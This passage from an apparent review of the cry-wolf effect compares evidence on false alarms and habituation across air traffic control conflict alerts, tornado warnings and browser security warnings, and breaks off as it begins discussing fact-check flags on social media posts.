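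A controller who has already dealt with a conflict does not need to trust the alert, and one who has not can usually check it on the display. Laboratory volunteers also largely stopped ignoring unreliable alarms when they could check them, if they were not too busy. Checking probably takes less extra effort for controllers than for the volunteers, since watching traffic is already their job.

This protection depends on how well the controller can picture the traffic. Wickens's team found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers were more inclined to leave it to the alert system (reliance) but less inclined to act when an alert came (compliance). The researchers thought the system might need changes for these conflicts, but saw no need to revise the software substantially.

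The study also covered only five centres, so differences in traffic, procedures or staff experience could have hidden a moderate cry-wolf effect. No centre had a very trustworthy or very poor alert to compare with the others. Every centre's PPV was in the range where volunteers in the experiment by Getty's group mostly responded quickly, so controllers might have responded just as well without any independent knowledge.

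Radar tracks are also an imperfect record of controllers' responses, because a routine turn can look like a response to an alert and a spoken warning does not appear in them. In the voice recordings, controllers gave a traffic advisory or safety alert to 91% of the aircraft that received any response, but told only about a third to change course, speed, altitude or route. Once a controller has moved an aircraft, researchers can only estimate whether it would otherwise have lost separation.

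A study of a few hundred alerts is unlikely to capture the rare failures that cause accidents. The FAA commissioned its report after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed the alert or responded to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had identified similar failures in 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006. Allendoerfer's group found no such case among 1,573 conflict alerts. But if controllers wrongly ignored one alert in 5,000, a sample of that size would probably contain no examples. The 36,705 conflict alerts that the group originally collected, from about a week at 22 facilities, would contain about seven.

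The accident investigations do not establish a cry-wolf effect either, because a controller can also miss an alert through distraction or because the sound is too quiet. Wickens's study is good evidence against a large effect in everyday traffic, where controllers usually see conflicts coming. It is weaker evidence about cases where a controller has overlooked a conflict and most needs the alert.

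### Alerts that controllers did not need

The FAA researchers counted "nuisance alerts", a broader category than false alerts. A nuisance alert may be correct by the software's rules but gives the controller no useful information. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of altitude warnings in en route airspace were unnecessary, meaning that controllers made no recorded response and no operational error followed. The 2007 report also gives a higher estimate, which includes alerts that came after the controller had acted.

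| Airspace | Type of alert | Alerts examined | No response and no error | Higher estimate of unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route | Conflict | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| En route | Low altitude | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Around airports | Conflict | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Around airports | Low altitude | 132 | 61% | 87% |

Many of these alerts involved flights that were meant to be close to each other or to the ground. Of the aircraft in en route altitude warnings, 85% had a special status, for example as military aircraft in reserved airspace or as training flights with manoeuvres agreed in advance. Other alerts were shorter than the time a controller and pilot would need to resolve a conflict. In a larger sample, 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted for only one radar update, or at most 12 seconds.

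The percentages are probably not typical of the whole system, because the researchers mostly chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts. The 91% figure also comes from only 46 warnings. The method counts an alert as a nuisance whenever the controller did nothing and no error followed, so it cannot distinguish a controller who correctly judged that no action was needed from one who missed the alert and was lucky.

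Allendoerfer's group nevertheless urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts "a top priority". They warned that so many of them could desensitise controllers, but they based this on research in other fields and acknowledged that their own data did not show how the alerts affected performance. When controllers had not acted before a conflict alert, they took a median of 78 seconds after it to give their first traffic advisory. The researchers think that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, so the delay may not be a cry-wolf effect.

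Reducing nuisance alerts may be worthwhile even if controllers respond well to true ones, because every alert interrupts other work. Accident investigators found that someone at one facility had muted the loudspeaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

### A system with almost no true alerts

A much less reliable system was in use in West Africa in 2023. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), examined all 315 conflict alerts recorded in the upper airspace there over 11 months. Three experienced controllers checked the number of aircraft in each alert and the distance between them, and judged 313 of the alerts (99.4%) to be false.

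Most of the false alerts occurred because the system treated one aircraft as two at the same place and altitude. It received each aircraft's position from both radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts, and sometimes failed to merge the two. This error caused 229 alerts that each involved only one aircraft. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. Of the 57 alerts that involved two aircraft, only two met the system's definition of a conflict.

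The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Seven (27%) said they simply inhibited the false alerts, while the other 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Nineteen of the 26 reported a heavier workload, and ten reported that false alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation.

Alerts seem more likely to have been inhibited because nearly all conflict alerts were false than because alerts were frequent, which is the reason the paper gives. The system produced fewer than one conflict alert a day on average. The seven controllers' answers therefore suggest a cry-wolf effect, although they may have recognised many false alerts at a glance from the double label on one aircraft.

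No incident occurred, and the researchers suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts using other, more accurate tools. This fits the idea that independent knowledge protects against the consequences of a bad alert. But there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so the study could not test whether controllers would respond to a real emergency.

### The altitude warning at Guam

False alerts can also lead an institution to turn off a warning, so the people who might have responded never receive it. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground about three nautical miles from Guam's airport while approaching to land at night. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

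Guam's radar facility had a minimum safe altitude warning system covering a radius of 55 nautical miles. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the FAA had intentionally inhibited it within 54 nautical miles of the radar because controllers were getting too many nuisance alerts. The system remained active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, about 4% of the original area, and the crash site was far inside the inhibited area.

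NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces the change to settings prepared in March 1993, which were reportedly meant to last only until staff found a better solution. The agreement was not documented. The settings took effect in February 1995, and new software carried them over in April 1996. An FAA evaluation in July 1995 recorded the restriction as an "informational" item that required no action, and another in April 1997 did not mention it.

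Investigators ran a simulation with the system's original settings. It produced a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before the crash, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The NTSB concluded that this would have been enough time for the radar controller to contact the airport tower, the tower to warn the crew and the crew to avoid the accident.

FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that the main causes were the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. The board listed the FAA's inhibition of the warning system as a contributing factor. It is uncertain whether the controller would have responded to the missing alert in time. He had stopped monitoring the flight, and a separate system displayed a warning about six seconds before impact, but without a sound. Still, a controller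 who is not watching an aircraft has no independent knowledge of its descent, and an audible alert might have drawn his attention back to it.

The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alerts a day. That suggests a less drastic remedy had been available. The agency also flight-tested the warnings at 23 other sites and found another inhibited area, in South Carolina, that it had not known about.

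Some organisations still turn off alerts they consider a nuisance, much as an online platform might withdraw a content flag after complaints. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), a working paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, describes a European approach unit that switched off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the unit's separation rules. A South American service silenced an alarm that would otherwise have rung all day but kept the visual alerts on.

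In two countries in the Americas, controllers can dismiss an early advisory once they have begun to deal with a conflict. If loss of separation becomes imminent, they get a second alert, which they cannot suppress until the aircraft are safely apart. Allendoerfer's group had recommended a similar "snooze function" in 2007.

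## Tornado warnings

Most people who receive a tornado warning, unlike air traffic controllers, have no radar or training, and they decide for themselves whether to take shelter. They may look outside or turn on the television first, but rain or darkness can hide a tornado, and it may arrive before they can confirm it. Forecasters in the United States issue thousands of tornado warnings a year, and about seven in ten are false alarms.

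### How often warnings are false

The National Weather Service (NWS) issues a tornado watch when conditions favour tornadoes over the next several hours. It issues a tornado warning when someone has sighted a tornado or radar shows signs of one, such as intense rotation within a storm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a warning describes the area at risk, the period it covers, the hazard and the recommended precautions. It reaches the public through sirens, television, radio and mobile phones. Officials advise people to shelter immediately, and those in cars or mobile homes to find shelter elsewhere.

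Until October 2007, warnings covered whole counties. Forecasters now outline a smaller area along the storm's likely track. The NWS counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area while the warning is in force. Its main measure of false alarms is

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 1 − PPV

Forecasters cannot easily calculate the false-alarm rate because they have no natural way to count the safe cases, which could include every quiet hour in every town.

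The false alarm ratio for tornado warnings was 76% in fiscal year 2003, 74% in 2004 and 77% in 2005, according to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget*. When the National Weather Service (NWS) missed its target in 2005, it explained that detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms, and that emergency managers and the media found this "tolerable" in return for earlier warnings. The current target is 71% or less. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that the NWS had met it in nine of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022. Graham (2026), in *From Vision to Value*, reports 3,014 tornado warnings for 2025. At a ratio of 71%, about 2,140 of those would have been false.

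The NWS reduced false alarms partly by accepting more misses. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) dates the largest change to 2012, the year after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters began to require stronger evidence before warning. The false-alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that had a warning and the average lead time (the time between the warning and the tornado). In several years since 2008, warnings covered only 57% to 64% of tornado activity, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from NOAA, the NWS's parent agency.

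### Near misses

A warning that the NWS counts as correct can look false to most of the people who receive it. If a tornado destroys a farm ten miles from a house, the people in the house may see only rain.

Suppose a warning covers 300 square miles and has a 30% chance of being followed by a tornado. If the tornado's track is ten miles long and a quarter of a mile wide, it covers 2.5 square miles, or less than 1% of the area. A household in the area then has about a 1 in 400 chance of being hit. For that household, the warning's PPV is 0.0025, even though the official PPV is 0.3.

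Sheltering can still be the right decision. By the response rule for alarms, it is worthwhile if the benefit of being sheltered when a tornado hits is at least 399 times the cost of sheltering unnecessarily. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 an hour. At that rate, half an hour in a basement costs under $6, so sheltering would be worthwhile if its benefit in a direct hit exceeded about $2,300. Most people would surely value it at far more. The calculation is less favourable for people in mobile homes, who may have to drive through the storm to reach shelter.

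*Thinking Outside the Polygon*, which uses surveys taken after two storm systems in Oklahoma in 2016, reports that people inside a warned area seldom missed the warning, but people outside one surprisingly often believed they were in it. To people who made this mistake, the warning was a false alarm, though it may count as a hit in the official figures.

Nearby tornadoes can also make an official false alarm seem justified. On days with tornadoes, more than half of the false alarms come after the last tornado has ended, according to *Examining Subdaily Tornado Warning Performance and Associated Environmental Characteristics* (2021). Someone who sees the damage on the evening news may well think the later warning was reasonable.

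People do not agree on what a false alarm is. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people to define the term. About 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to. A further 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

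### Deaths and injuries

The best-known evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). The study used records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to relate each tornado's deaths and injuries to the recent false-alarm ratio in that part of the country, controlling for the tornado's strength and other influences. If people in places with many false alarms are slower to shelter, similar tornadoes should harm more people there.

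Simmons and Sutter found that when the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The ranges reflect different ways of defining the local area and different periods for counting false alarms, and the effect appeared in all of them. They estimated that the decline in the national ratio over the study period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

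Longer lead times reduced casualties by about as much as fewer false alarms did, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the NWS could not save lives simply by trading one for the other. But Simmons later saw merit in reducing false alarms even if that meant missing some storms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

The study infers the cry-wolf effect from its supposed consequences, without observing how anyone responded to a warning. Other differences between places could produce the same pattern. Bewley's group found that false-alarm ratios varied widely between forecast offices, even between offices with similar numbers of tornadoes. They could not identify why, but suggested that experience, training and staffing might matter. If an overstretched office issues more false alarms and also gives less useful warnings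 of real tornadoes, more people will die there even if nobody has lost trust. False alarms also tend to be more common in sparsely populated areas, where people may have further to go for shelter or medical help.

NOAA told the evaluators that under 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and that about a quarter of those kill five or more, so a few disasters can strongly affect an analysis of deaths. Injuries are more common, and the similar result for them makes it less likely that the finding is due to chance, though differences between places could still explain it.

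### What people report doing

Surveys come closer to measuring behaviour. Trainor's group telephoned households after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what people had done. The group compared the answers with each county's official false-alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to act. According to the paper's regression coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false-alarm ratios and protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

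That caution is justified, partly because everyone interviewed about an event lived in the same county, so the 804 interviews supply at most 17 different ratios. The events also ranged from false alarms to a violent tornado, which people had more reason to shelter from. The three years included the year of the event, so a real tornado would have lowered the county's ratio while giving residents a stronger reason to act. That could link lower ratios with more action even without a cry-wolf effect. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented.

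*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to study trust in the National Weather Service (NWS). People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the NWS less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. The researchers then compared the answers with official records of warnings and tornadoes. Actual errors, knowledge and demographic characteristics each explained part of the difference in how accurate people thought the system was. These results support each step by which false alarms might reduce protective action, but for the last step the survey measured only what people said they would do.

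Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Perhaps people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to warnings, so they notice more false alarms and shelter more often. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish this explanation from an effect of the false alarms themselves.

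| Survey | Do people's estimates follow the actual ratio? | Higher actual ratio and protective action | Higher perceived error and protective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripberger and colleagues | Partly | Indirect link, through perceived accuracy and trust | Less trust and weaker intention to act |
| Trainor and colleagues | Hardly at all | Less action | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | No | No link | More action |

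### Actual and perceived false alarms

Most people seem to underestimate how often warnings are false. Trainor's group asked respondents to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 65% answered 1 or 2. The official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Ratings barely correlated with the official ratio (0.075), and the correlation disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors. People who trusted their local weather providers gave lower ratings. Trainor's group notes that its respondents had recently been through severe weather, which may have made false alarms seem rarer. Lim's group also found that residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

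This is partly because the public, unlike most laboratory volunteers, does not routinely hear when a warning was false. A family that shelters for half an hour and hears nothing more may assume that the tornado struck somewhere else. Readers of content flags also tend not to learn when a flag was wrong.

It is therefore puzzling that Trainor's group found a link between behaviour and the actual false-alarm ratio but not the perceived one. The survey cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. People may respond to experience without being able to turn it into an estimate. For example, they may have stopped going to the basement after several uneventful warnings, yet still say that false alarms are rare because they consider those warnings justified. Alternatively, the ratio may be correlated with some other feature of the counties or storms that affects behaviour.

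The casualty and survey studies support a modest cry-wolf effect among the public but do not establish one. Simmons and Sutter's result is the most consistent evidence for it, although it depends on comparing places that may differ in other ways. Lim's surveys are serious evidence against it, because Lim looked directly for a link between false alarms and protective action and did not find one. There is little evidence that people keep an accurate count of false alarms and reduce their response to match, as many volunteers in the alarm experiments did. People's beliefs about warnings seem to depend more on trust than on the official false-alarm ratio.

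Better data on behaviour could settle more of these questions. Bewley's group found that the National Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its messages. Through its Tornado Tales project, the National Severe Storms Laboratory is collecting accounts of how people receive severe weather alerts and what they do next (NSSL, 2026).

### Stating a probability

An experiment can vary false alarms without changing anything else about a place or a storm. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computer aid. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The share of false alarms in the advice varied between groups.

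More false alarms reduced trust in the advice and compliance with it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a moderate effect. Slightly lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change compliance or the quality of decisions. Decisions were worse when the share was very high or very low, presumably because advice with few false alarms also misses more freezing nights. If the same holds for tornadoes, cutting the false alarm ratio from 75% to 70% would do little to improve public response, and the extra misses could do harm.

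Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions. Advice to salt without a probability looks the same whether the chance of ice is 30% or 90%, and a warm night makes the advice seem mistaken. Participants who know the probability can salt when the risk justifies the cost, and a warm night after a 30% forecast doesn't surprise them.

Probabilities might not help as much in tornado warnings. Participants in the experiment made the same decision many times, learned the outcome each time and risked only the task's rewards. A household may face only a few warnings a year and has minutes to decide. The choice of probability also matters. For the 300-square-mile warning in the example, forecasters could truthfully give a 30% chance of a tornado in the area or a 1 in 400 chance of a hit on any one house, and the second figure might persuade people not to take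 shelter. LeClerc and Joslyn gave participants advice on what to do along with the probability, which seems safer for tornadoes than giving a number alone.

Agencies can also explain false alarms afterwards. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source. For tornadoes, this could mean telling residents that a storm had been rotating strongly but weakened before it reached them. Such an explanation might persuade residents that the warning was justified, though it would also draw attention to false alarms that many people had not noticed.

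Earlier warnings may create a different problem. Black and Ashley (2011) describe an analysis by Simmons and Sutter in which lead times of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. They suggest that people may decide a warning is false if no tornado appears soon. Another possible explanation is that the longest-lasting tornadoes, which are often the strongest, give forecasters more time to warn. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* describes a new forecasting system that can give up to two hours' notice. In March 2025, forecasters used it to alert first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. If forecasters start warning the public that early, they will need to say when the danger is likely to arrive, so that people do not mistake an hour of calm for a false alarm.

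## Browser warnings about unsafe websites

Web browsers also warn people who have no special training. Someone trying to log in to a bank may see a full-page warning instead of the site and have to choose between going back and continuing. Browser warnings are the older type of warning most similar to content flags, since software shows both to ordinary users in the middle of another task. Browser makers can also record what people do after each warning, which nobody can do for tornado warnings.

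### What the warnings detect

Browsers show malware warnings for sites that may infect a visitor's computer, and phishing warnings for sites that trick visitors into giving away passwords or other private information. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how Chrome and Firefox detected these sites at the time. Each browser kept a copy of Google's Safe Browsing list of suspicious sites. If a user tried to visit a listed site, the browser checked with Google that the site was still on the list before showing a warning. False alarms were so rare that Akhawe and Felt call them negligible, which means the PPV was close to 1.

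Certificate warnings, also called SSL warnings after an encryption protocol, are about the connection to a site. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, which the browser checks against a set of authorities it trusts. The check fails if an attacker has intercepted the connection and is impersonating the site. But it also fails if the certificate has expired, was issued for a different web address or comes from an issuer the browser does not recognise.

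Most of these failures used to have harmless causes. A site's owner might forget to renew a certificate, or use it on a part of the site it did not cover. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* lists other causes, including antivirus software, a wrong clock on the user's computer and "captive portals", the login pages of public wireless networks. Browsers usually could not tell such problems from an attack. According to earlier research cited by Akhawe and Felt, 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off false warnings because they were misconfigured.

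Suppose one certificate warning in 1,000 signals a real attack. By the response rule for alarms, leaving the site is worthwhile only if the attack would do more than 999 times as much harm as leaving unnecessarily. That may be true for a bank, but probably not for a library catalogue.

### How often people continue

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) tested how people responded to certificate warnings on their bank's site and on a university library's site. People were only slightly more careful with the bank. In the laboratory study, as Akhawe and Felt summarise it, 100 participants looked up information online. On the bank's site, 90% of Firefox 2 users, 90% of Internet Explorer 7 users and 55% of Firefox 3 users continued past the warning. On the library's site, 95% of Firefox 2 users, 100% of Internet Explorer 7 users and 60% of Firefox 3 users did so.

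Results like these encouraged security researchers to believe that users ignore warnings whatever the risk. But participants may have been less careful because they were in a laboratory. When another team repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a separate study of bank logins, 53% of all participants continued, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

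Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using telemetry, the usage data that browsers send to their makers if users agree. They analysed 25,405,944 warnings from 2013, all of which users could bypass. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users bypassed.

| Type of warning | Firefox warnings recorded | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome warnings recorded | Chrome click-through rate |
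|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2,163,866 | 7.2% | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 100,004 | 9.1% | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 10,976 | 33.0% | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

For five of the six combinations of browser and warning, most users turned back. This is strong evidence against the belief that people ignore all warnings, because it comes from real browsing, where users were themselves at risk. However, the exception, Chrome's certificate warning, made up about two-thirds of the warnings recorded. At the rates in the table, users bypassed roughly half of all warnings.

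Users were much more likely to heed warnings that were nearly always right than warnings that were often wrong, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Chrome users bypassed certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users did. The Firefox figure is less certain because it comes from a small sample of people testing a pre-release version.

Part of the gap came from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times. This user would bypass one of two warnings in Firefox, a click-through rate of 50%, but nine of ten in Chrome, a rate of 90%. Chrome also did not let users continue to some important sites, where they might have been more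 cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this restriction could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

Some users thought about the warnings even when they continued. Firefox's certificate warning led to a second window with a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time, which suggests that they still had doubts about the site. In 14.6% of cases, they closed the window without accepting the certificate.

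Akhawe and Felt could not tell from the telemetry which certificate warnings were false, so a high click-through rate might reflect carelessness or good judgement. Their sample also included only people who had agreed to share data, and these people may be more willing than others to click through warnings.

### Why people continue

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) describes a survey that asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, in their browsers, why they responded as they did to real warnings. Their reasons were numerous and varied with the context, and the researchers did not find a single dominant problem, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions. This is evidence against the idea that people click without thinking, but a survey is a poor way to detect habituation, because someone who has stopped noticing a warning may not know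 it and may give a sensible-sounding reason afterwards.

Trust in a familiar site can outweigh a correct warning. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, while Firefox's hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to well-known sites that sometimes load an advertisement from a malicious source. Chrome then warned users about the whole page, and those who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. They were in effect checking it against the site's reputation, which was no evidence that the advertisement was safe.

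Confidence in one's technical skill may have a similar effect. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Little malware targets Linux, but Linux gives no extra protection against a site that asks for a password.

Few people looked for more evidence. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the sample opened "Technical Details". In the alarm experiments by Manzey's group, by contrast, volunteers checked almost every unreliable alarm when they could open an image that showed whether the alarm was correct. A technical explanation of a certificate error is much less useful to most people, because it rarely makes clear whether an attack is under way.

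Users also gave the least consideration to the most common certificate errors. Certificates from an untrusted issuer caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users bypassed 81.8% of them. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users bypassed 57.4%. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of "warning fatigue". But a site with an untrusted issuer sets off a warning every time, so regular visitors may have learned that the warning was false. An expired certificate is more surprising because the site used to work. The telemetry therefore cannot distinguish a cry-wolf effect from the effect of repetition.

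### How attention falls without false alarms

Brain imaging is a more direct way to study habituation to repeated warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply when people saw a warning for the second time, and fell further with later viewings. *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) found that activity also declined for pictures of ordinary software, but less steeply than for security warnings.

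These experiments did not follow people from one day to the next. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days and tracked their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each, and 20 warnings that appeared in four different versions. The versions added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or grow. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to distinguish habituation from general tiredness. Each image stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants rated how serious each warning was.

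Attention fell both within each day and over the week. Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the overall decline. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days but none on the fifth. The eye-tracking data suggested that recovery weakened steadily through the week, but the brain scans did not confirm this.

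This decline happened without any false alarms. Participants were looking at pictures in a scanner, with no website to visit and no real danger to check the warnings against, so they had no reason to think the warnings were wrong. A chatbot's repeated disclaimer could lose people's attention in the same way even if it were always accurate.

Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, within a day and across the week. Attention did not recover more overnight with these warnings, so their advantage came from slowing the decline. The experiment had only 15 participants, who each saw 260 images a day, so it is better evidence that people habituate to warnings than of how quickly they do so in ordinary life.

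### From attention to behaviour

People who pay less attention to a familiar warning may still behave safely if they recognise it at a glance and turn back. Vance and colleagues tested whether behaviour becomes less safe as attention falls, using 102 students who spent three working weeks choosing and reviewing apps for their own phones. Before each installation, a screen listed the app's permissions. The researchers told students to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording through the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

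Students saw an average of 4.74 permission screens a day. One group always saw the same design, while the other saw 16 designs in rotation, with a change each time. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the group that saw the same design rejected only 55%, compared with 76% in the other group. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app, although this estimate was imprecise.

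Unlike the scanner experiment, this one could have produced a cry-wolf effect. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have learned to regard the danger as unreal. In addition, about 63% of the permission screens listed only harmless requests. But these conditions were the same for both groups, so they do not easily explain why one group's rejection rate fell by 32 percentage points and the other's by 11. The 21-point difference is good evidence that repetition matters. The remaining 11-point decline could come from habituation to the changing screens, a cry-wolf effect, or boredom with the task.

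People can also become habituated to a warning they have rarely seen. *The Fog of Warnings* describes two field experiments and an fMRI experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The researchers reduced this effect by giving the warnings a different look or requiring a different kind of response. So people may ignore even a rare warning if it resembles the harmless messages they dismiss every day.

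### Remedies

Removing false triggers deals with the cry-wolf effect and reduces repetition. The ideal in Felt's slides is to warn users only when they are under attack. Many harmless errors have a recognisable cause. For example, a browser that detects a wrong clock can ask the user to correct it. Akhawe and Felt also considered systems that verify a certificate without a trusted issuer, by comparing how it appears from different points on the internet. They estimated that this would remove 38% to 56% of certificate warnings, but warnings about certificates that name the wrong site would remain.

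Browsers can also stop repeating a warning that a user has already judged false. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, found that eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember such decisions. They argue that repeated warnings make a browser seem less trustworthy without making the user safer. Firefox limited the risk of remembering by storing an exception only for the same certificate on the same site, so an attacker who used a different faulty certificate would still have set off a warning.

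Browsers can sometimes remove the danger without asking the user to decide. When an otherwise safe page included content from a malicious site, Firefox blocked that content and displayed the rest of the page without a warning. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which users who trusted the site had reason to doubt.

For some sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, Chrome did not let users continue past a certificate error. This applied to 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox. Blocking protects people even if they have stopped believing warnings, but a false alarm then locks everyone out of the site. Blocking therefore suits cases where the browser is almost certain of an attack or where the possible harm is very large.

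Warnings that interrupt people also work better than those they can overlook. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails. Among those who clicked a link, the attack fooled 90% of people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not stop them from using the site. It fooled 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. The difference between the two interrupting warnings shows that design also mattered. By 2018, according to the survey of Chrome and Firefox users, improved designs had made people more likely to heed warnings.

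The evidence that extra steps deter people from continuing is weaker. Chrome's designers added a second click to the browser's malware and phishing warnings as a deterrent, yet users bypassed these warnings more often than Firefox's one-click versions. About 85% of people who reached the last step of Firefox's three-click certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then carry it out, although a much more difficult process might still deter them.

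Making the safe choice easy may help people who do not understand the warning. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a small study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, reports how participants responded to a certificate warning. Five chose "Back to safety". One took the warning icon to mean "do not look at it". A sixth switched tabs, and none continued to the site.

Blocking, interruption and extra clicks work only when the user is about to do something that the software can stop. A social media platform could use them by covering a post until the reader chooses to see it, or by asking for confirmation before the reader shares it. A label beneath a visible post does not stop the user from doing anything, and people may have read the post before they notice the label. Removing false triggers and varying a warning's appearance do not depend on stopping an action, so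 platforms could use them with labels too.

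## Fact-check flags on social media posts

Judging whether a social media post is false is much harder than checking whether a website's certificate has expired. Someone has to pick out a claim, look for evidence and reach a verdict that others may dispute. By then, many readers have seen the post without a flag.

### How a post comes to be flagged

Professional fact-checkers research a claim and publish a verdict with their reasons. A platform that works with them then attaches a falsehood flag to posts that make the claim. According to MIT Sloan, most major platforms had such partnerships in September 2024.

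Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of posts, so platforms also use software to find other posts that repeat claims fact-checkers have already judged. This automated matching spreads mistakes as quickly as correct verdicts. The software may also flag a post that quotes a false claim to correct it.

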